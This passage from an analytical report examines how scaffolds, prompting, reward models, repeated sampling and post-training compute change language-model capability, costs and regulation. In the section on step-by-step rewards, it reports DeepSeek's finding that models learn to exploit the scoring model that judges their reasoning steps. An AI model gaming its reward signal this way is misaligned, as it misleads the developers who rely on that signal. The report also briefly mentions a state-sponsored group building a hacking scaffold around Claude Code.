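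ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, which may explain some of the 28 points. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the difference between their scores depended on the model. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 84% to 85% with both. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test, scored 23% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, well below its scores with the other scaffolds.

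### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. METR compared commercial scaffolds with its own agents, which it had developed over years and which suited the models being tested. Gundlach and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, even searching the web, and they warned that their results depend heavily on this choice. A new scaffold can thus bring a large gain over a poor one but little over a good one. This would explain why Claude Code made a large difference to Opus 4.5 on one benchmark and none on another.

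The leaderboard's specialist scaffolds were also built for particular benchmarks, an advantage that Claude Code and Codex lacked in METR's tests. Gundlach and colleagues noted that these scaffolds may work less well elsewhere. The studies also measured different things. METR gave its agents millions of tokens and measured how long a task they could complete, so a scaffold that achieved the same success for a tenth of the price would have shown no benefit.

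Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but ran them all with reasoning switched off because the cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes a model plan first and check its work may do some of what the model would otherwise do in its own chain of thought, so the gains could be smaller with reasoning switched on.

Better scaffolds do not always need more inference compute, although LATS increased it roughly eightyfold. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt across Starace's five models, compared with about 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. ReAct also wrote the most output. The structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often, but Starace could not establish why.

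### Step-by-step prompts

Reasoning models already do the step-by-step reasoning that chain-of-thought prompting is meant to produce. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that putting worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's performance. It advised users to describe the problem and the answer format they wanted instead.

Other experiments found no reliable benefit from step-by-step prompts. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared them with direct prompts on 40 problems about clinical evidence. Step-by-step prompts raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 5 points, left Gemini 2.5's unchanged and lowered o3's by half a point. With so few problems, even the 5-point gain may be chance. In a planning task from *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), step-by-step prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With them, GPT-5-mini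 more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for small reasoning models, most of them open models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Step-by-step prompts improved their mathematics scores in 72% of cases. But the baseline was unusually weak. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the 2024 AIME problems without such a prompt and 43.3% with worked examples, whereas DeepSeek had reported 72.6% for the same model. Many of the unprompted responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so the prompts may have helped mainly by getting the models to reason when something in the set-up had stopped them.

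The benefit had also begun to shrink in some ordinary models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested three pairs of older and newer models on 218 Python programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made it worse, probably because developers now train models to do what users once had to prompt for. The newer Qwen model still gained substantially from worked examples. Davidson and colleagues had expected significant further improvement in prompting, but this has not happened for step-by-step prompts on reasoning models. These experiments did not test prompts that supply context or instructions for a particular job.

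### Step-by-step rewards and tree search

The 2023 survey credited step-by-step feedback for verifiers with a CEG of about 8. DeepSeek tried the same idea in reasoning training and, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, ran into three problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, models learn to exploit the scoring model that judges their steps, so developers have to keep retraining the scoring model.

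DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Its version split an answer into parts and used a second model, called the value model, to estimate which partial answers were promising. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model that judged partial answers accurately.

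The 2023 estimates were for a different use, so these failures do not refute them. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that step-level judges are good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues trained them to do, and that tree search can improve a finished model's answers. It also cautions that its early failures do not rule out using either method to produce a good reasoning model. But R1 made a large gain with the simpler method of rewarding correct final answers, so neither technique was necessary for one.

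### Repeated sampling

Davidson and colleagues suspected that majority voting and best-of-n would bring only a one-time gain. Figures in *DeepSeek-R1* for the 2024 AIME show how much voting adds to different models:

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| Small model fine-tuned on R1's outputs, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
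| The same, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| The same, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |

Voting helps when a model gives the correct answer more often than any other but still often gets the problem wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and gives its most common wrong answer in 20%, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always pick the correct answer. If it is correct in only 10% of attempts, the same vote will almost always pick the wrong one. On these problems, GPT-4o usually gave a wrong answer more often than the correct one. R1 was often right already, so it had less to gain from voting.

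Voting was therefore no substitute for reasoning training. On a wider set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o used 711 tokens per answer and R1 used 8,793. Taking sixteen votes from GPT-4o used more tokens than one answer from R1 and barely improved GPT-4o's score. But voting still helps models that have had reasoning training, so the gain is "one-time" only in the sense that the method has hardly changed. Each new model can benefit from it again until its single answers are nearly perfect.

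Sampling can replace some of the long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt that made reasoning models skip their long chain of thought, and drew several short answers instead. With similar token budgets, the short answers were more likely to include a correct one than answers with long reasoning at most sample sizes. Combined with a method for selecting the best answer, they also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and waiting time. The Triframe scaffold also uses selection, generating and rating several possible actions at every step.

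### Model size and combinations

The evidence on whether larger models benefit more from enhancements is mixed. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on scaffolds. Excluding the interrupted attempts, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on easy questions shrank across Anthropic's models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may need little help with easy tasks and still gain from a good scaffold on hard ones. Gundlach and colleagues thought it likely that scaffolds help expensive models more, but said they could not show this with their data.

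Reasoning training fits the 2023 observation better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME problems, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary fine-tuned version. Small models can also gain a lot by imitating a larger one. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after its own reinforcement learning, while one that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers scored 72.6%.

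Results on combining enhancements are mixed. Step-by-step prompts add little to a model that has had reasoning training, presumably because the two have the same effect. In METR's 2024 study, later improvements to the agent added less than OpenAI's post-training had, which is consistent with diminishing returns but could also mean that the later techniques were weaker. By contrast, voting added more points to R1 than to GPT-4o, although the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning training.

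Measuring diminishing returns properly would require at least four versions of the same model: one with neither technique, one with each technique alone, and one with both. Expressing the result as a CEG would also require several model sizes for each version. None of these studies used such a design.

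## What post-training costs and who can afford it

Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. A year later, all of a model's post-training could still take less than 1%. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training, or about 0.2%. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the post-training cost about $10,000. The 5,000 hours don't include training the early R1 model whose outputs V3 learned from at this stage, which would have taken far more GPU-hours.

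### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2025 Epoch AI compiled public information on three reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1 it used an estimate by Ege Erdil, who put the reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, or 20% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning took under 1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model it was built from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the figure was under 0.01%. That run had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens.

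The Nvidia and Microsoft models were cheap because they learned from other reasoning models. Before any reinforcement learning, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither company paid to train those models. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra still scored about as well as R1 and o1, so we can't tell from a good score how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

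The 20% figure for R1 is probably too high. Erdil assumed the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* imply about 5.3 million attempts for R1-Zero, and the limits on response length cap the total at about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of Erdil's figure. The later rounds that turned R1-Zero into R1 would add tokens, but probably not enough to reach 2 trillion.

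OpenAI's chart at the launch of o3 showed ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which had come out about four months earlier. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly counted only reasoning training, since an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on AIME. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would need as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

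According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was likely the first GPT to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. The shift to post-training is probably the reason. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If the new reasoning techniques are worth a tenfold increase in pre-training, then $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of better post-training give the same performance, for $22 million instead of $202 million.

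OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, good training problems were scarce, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attributes even more to post-training. It says that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all have the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress.

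Other developers have since reported spending much larger shares on post-training than the 2023 survey found. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord reproduced the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that ratio but had not quite reached it.

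The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and builds its models on other developers' work. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version and spent more compute on post-training than the base model's pre-training had taken. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That means Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's. For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%, or 5.7 times the base model's. Some of this compute is not post-training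 in the usual sense, because Cursor also continues pre-training before it starts reinforcement learning.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of compute would be best to use on reinforcement learning for a frontier model. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the best share rose from about 20% to 28% of total compute, or from 25% to 39% of pre-training compute, as the best model size grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Performance changed little near the optimum, so a developer wouldn't need to hit it exactly.

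### Subtracting the cost from the gain

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) excludes the compute that the enhancement itself uses. That hardly mattered when fine-tuning took under 1% of pre-training compute, but it matters at the shares above. Suppose pre-training takes compute C, post-training adds fC, and the result matches a model trained with 9C and no enhancement. The developer has used (1 + f)C, so the net gain is 9/(1 + f).

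The table applies this formula to the reported shares. It is only an illustration, because the gross gain of 9 is Ho and Berg's estimate for o1 on one benchmark, and the other models' gains may be quite different.

| Model | Later training as a fraction of pre-training (f) | Net gain if the gross gain were 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 0.01 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 0.1 | below 8.2 |
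| DeepSeek-R1, by the 2025 estimate | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4, by xAI's chart | about 1 | 4.5 |
| Composer 2 | about 3 | 2.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | about 5.7 | 1.3 |

The lower rows probably understate the benefit, because developers spend more on post-training to raise the gross gain. Going from f = 0.2 to f = 1 multiplies total training compute by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is worthwhile if the gross gain rises from 9 to more than 15. Whether it does depends on how the gain grows with reinforcement-learning compute, the function Forethought found missing.

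The formula also assumes that one developer pays for both stages. Moonshot had already paid for Kimi K2.5 and released the weights, so Cursor only had to decide whether its own training was worth the money.

### Experiments before the final run

All these figures describe final training runs. Before a final run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. The 2023 cost estimates left this work out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the size of this work at three companies. Jean-Stanislas Denain also co-wrote the 2023 report.

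For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final runs. The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model, a plausible range of hardware efficiency, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

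| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about nine on other research compute, Z.ai about seven and MiniMax about three. These estimates have wide margins of error. For example, about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The other research spending also includes experiments on pre-training, so not all of it is a cost of post-training.

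Post-training needs many trial runs of its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, puts the training cost at $2.75 million and post-training time at about nine days. The developers ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings because there is less theory to guide the choice than in pre-training. Testing the intermediate versions also took a larger share of the compute, partly because reasoning models produce long answers.

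### The cost of each use

Ord's earlier essay had attributed most of the first reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking, which users pay for every time. Ord then concluded that replacing the extra thinking with more reinforcement learning would be very expensive.

The argument starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute therefore added roughly half as many points, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI's graph for o3 fits this estimate. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

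Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. If this improves the model as much as writing three times as many tokens would, it is well worth the money for a company with many users. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute. Ord expected one or two more affordable jumps after GPT-5. After those, gains from this method would have to come mostly from longer thinking.

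Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. Its author was again Denain, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Epoch AI agreed that extra inference often seems more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with it, but called the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin because Ord had read slopes off a few points on one company's graphs. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one small-scale study, an improved method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs. Newer curves from frontier models are not public, so these points cast doubt on the exact ratio without showing that reinforcement learning now scales as well as inference.

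Epoch AI also said that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning gets more concise and hardware improves. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five in a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a large dataset of the prices of running benchmarks and also found that costs were falling rapidly.

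At those rates, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about one and a half to two years. That helps users who are content with last year's capability, but those who always want the best model keep paying for long reasoning because each new frontier model starts at a high price. Epoch AI also warned that the trend may look faster than it is, since small models trained on larger models' outputs do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle on other tasks.

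### Copying, adapting and advancing

In 2023, Epoch AI expected that many actors could enhance frontier models with budgets of about $500,000 or less. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to achieve.

Copying a better model is the cheapest way to post-train. Phi-4-reasoning shows that a model needs little reinforcement learning once it has learned from a better one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models this way. A company that can learn from the leaders should also spend less on failed experiments. MiniMax's high share of spending on final training runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. Followers can stay fairly close to the leaders. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts its own model about three to six months behind the frontier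 in reasoning.

Adapting an open model costs more, but is within reach of a large company outside the AI industry. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, retrained the open model Qwen3.5-397B using at most 368 GPUs at a time. The model's average score across the company's chosen benchmarks rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its score on a benchmark of legal tasks for agents rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. Its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, so the retrained model is more a strong specialist than a better general-purpose model.

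The final run cost under $450,000, close to the 2023 figure of $500,000. But the whole project cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much, including staff, experiments, legal and tax experts, and outside suppliers. Chen and colleagues expect much of that work to be reusable, which would make the next model cheaper.

Advancing the frontier takes far more compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Cursor has repeatedly adapted other companies' models, but it is now training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of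 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

Scaffolds require no training budget. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites several outside groups that built systems for finding software vulnerabilities around existing models. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking scaffold around Claude Code. Once someone has published a scaffold's design, anyone with access to a suitable model can use it.

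### Rules based on training compute

Davidson and colleagues warned that rules based on training compute could miss capabilities added later. The European Union's AI Act relies on such thresholds, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that address companies modifying another company's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider with its own legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification.

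Many useful enhancements fall below that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 6 × 10²³ FLOP even by Erdil's high estimate, so an outside company could have turned V3 into a reasoning model as good as o1 without crossing the threshold. Scaffolds and longer thinking don't count towards it because they use no training compute. But Composer 2 would be far above the threshold if Robinson's figure was calculated by the Commission's method.

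*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission set the threshold high to spare small developers and expected few modifications to reach it. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission still assesses each case. They also treat the original developer differently, counting any later training by that developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to *EU Commission* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the rules by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The 2023 warning thus applies mainly to enhancements by outsiders and to techniques that involve no training.

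Goemans and colleagues argue more broadly that rules centred on the model become less effective as more of the improvement comes from inference, scaffolds and restricted data. One of their examples is a 4-billion-parameter model that matched o3-mini after researchers found a better way to combine many of its answers. They also cite the 2023 report for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. The report is weak support for that claim, because its gains of that size come from narrow tests or from a straight-line fit that Davidson and colleagues distrusted.

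Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the most impressive scaffolds use frontier models, so the model is still the best place to intervene. They accept that the model remains important. But they want to add controls on systems, companies and cloud services to the existing ones, because cheap enhancements let more people reach a given dangerous capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. They concede that the extra controls face serious legal and technical obstacles, especially monitoring cloud customers, which conflicts with privacy.

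### How large a safety buffer

The 2023 report also recommended a safety buffer, meaning that developers should act before tests show a dangerous capability, to allow for enhancements that others may add later. The case for some buffer is strong, because the published score of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard nearly doubled within about a week when someone tried a different scaffold.

The size of the margin is much harder to set. A developer can't derive it from a CEG of 5 to 30, because that range describes gains on ordinary benchmarks and is little help in judging how close a model is to, for example, carrying out a cyberattack alone. Goemans and colleagues suggest estimating what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than searching for the model's absolute limit. A developer could then test a model with a $5,000 budget for scaffolding or a $500,000 budget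 for fine-tuning, and set a different margin for each.

They also propose retesting models after release whenever public leaderboards or code repositories reveal a new technique. They expect gains from extra inference to be easier to forecast than gains from scaffolds, since inference follows more regular scaling curves. Repeated testing suits a model that people can reach only through its developer's servers, because the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A developer cannot take back released weights, so the margin has to cover every technique that people may add while the model remains useful to them.
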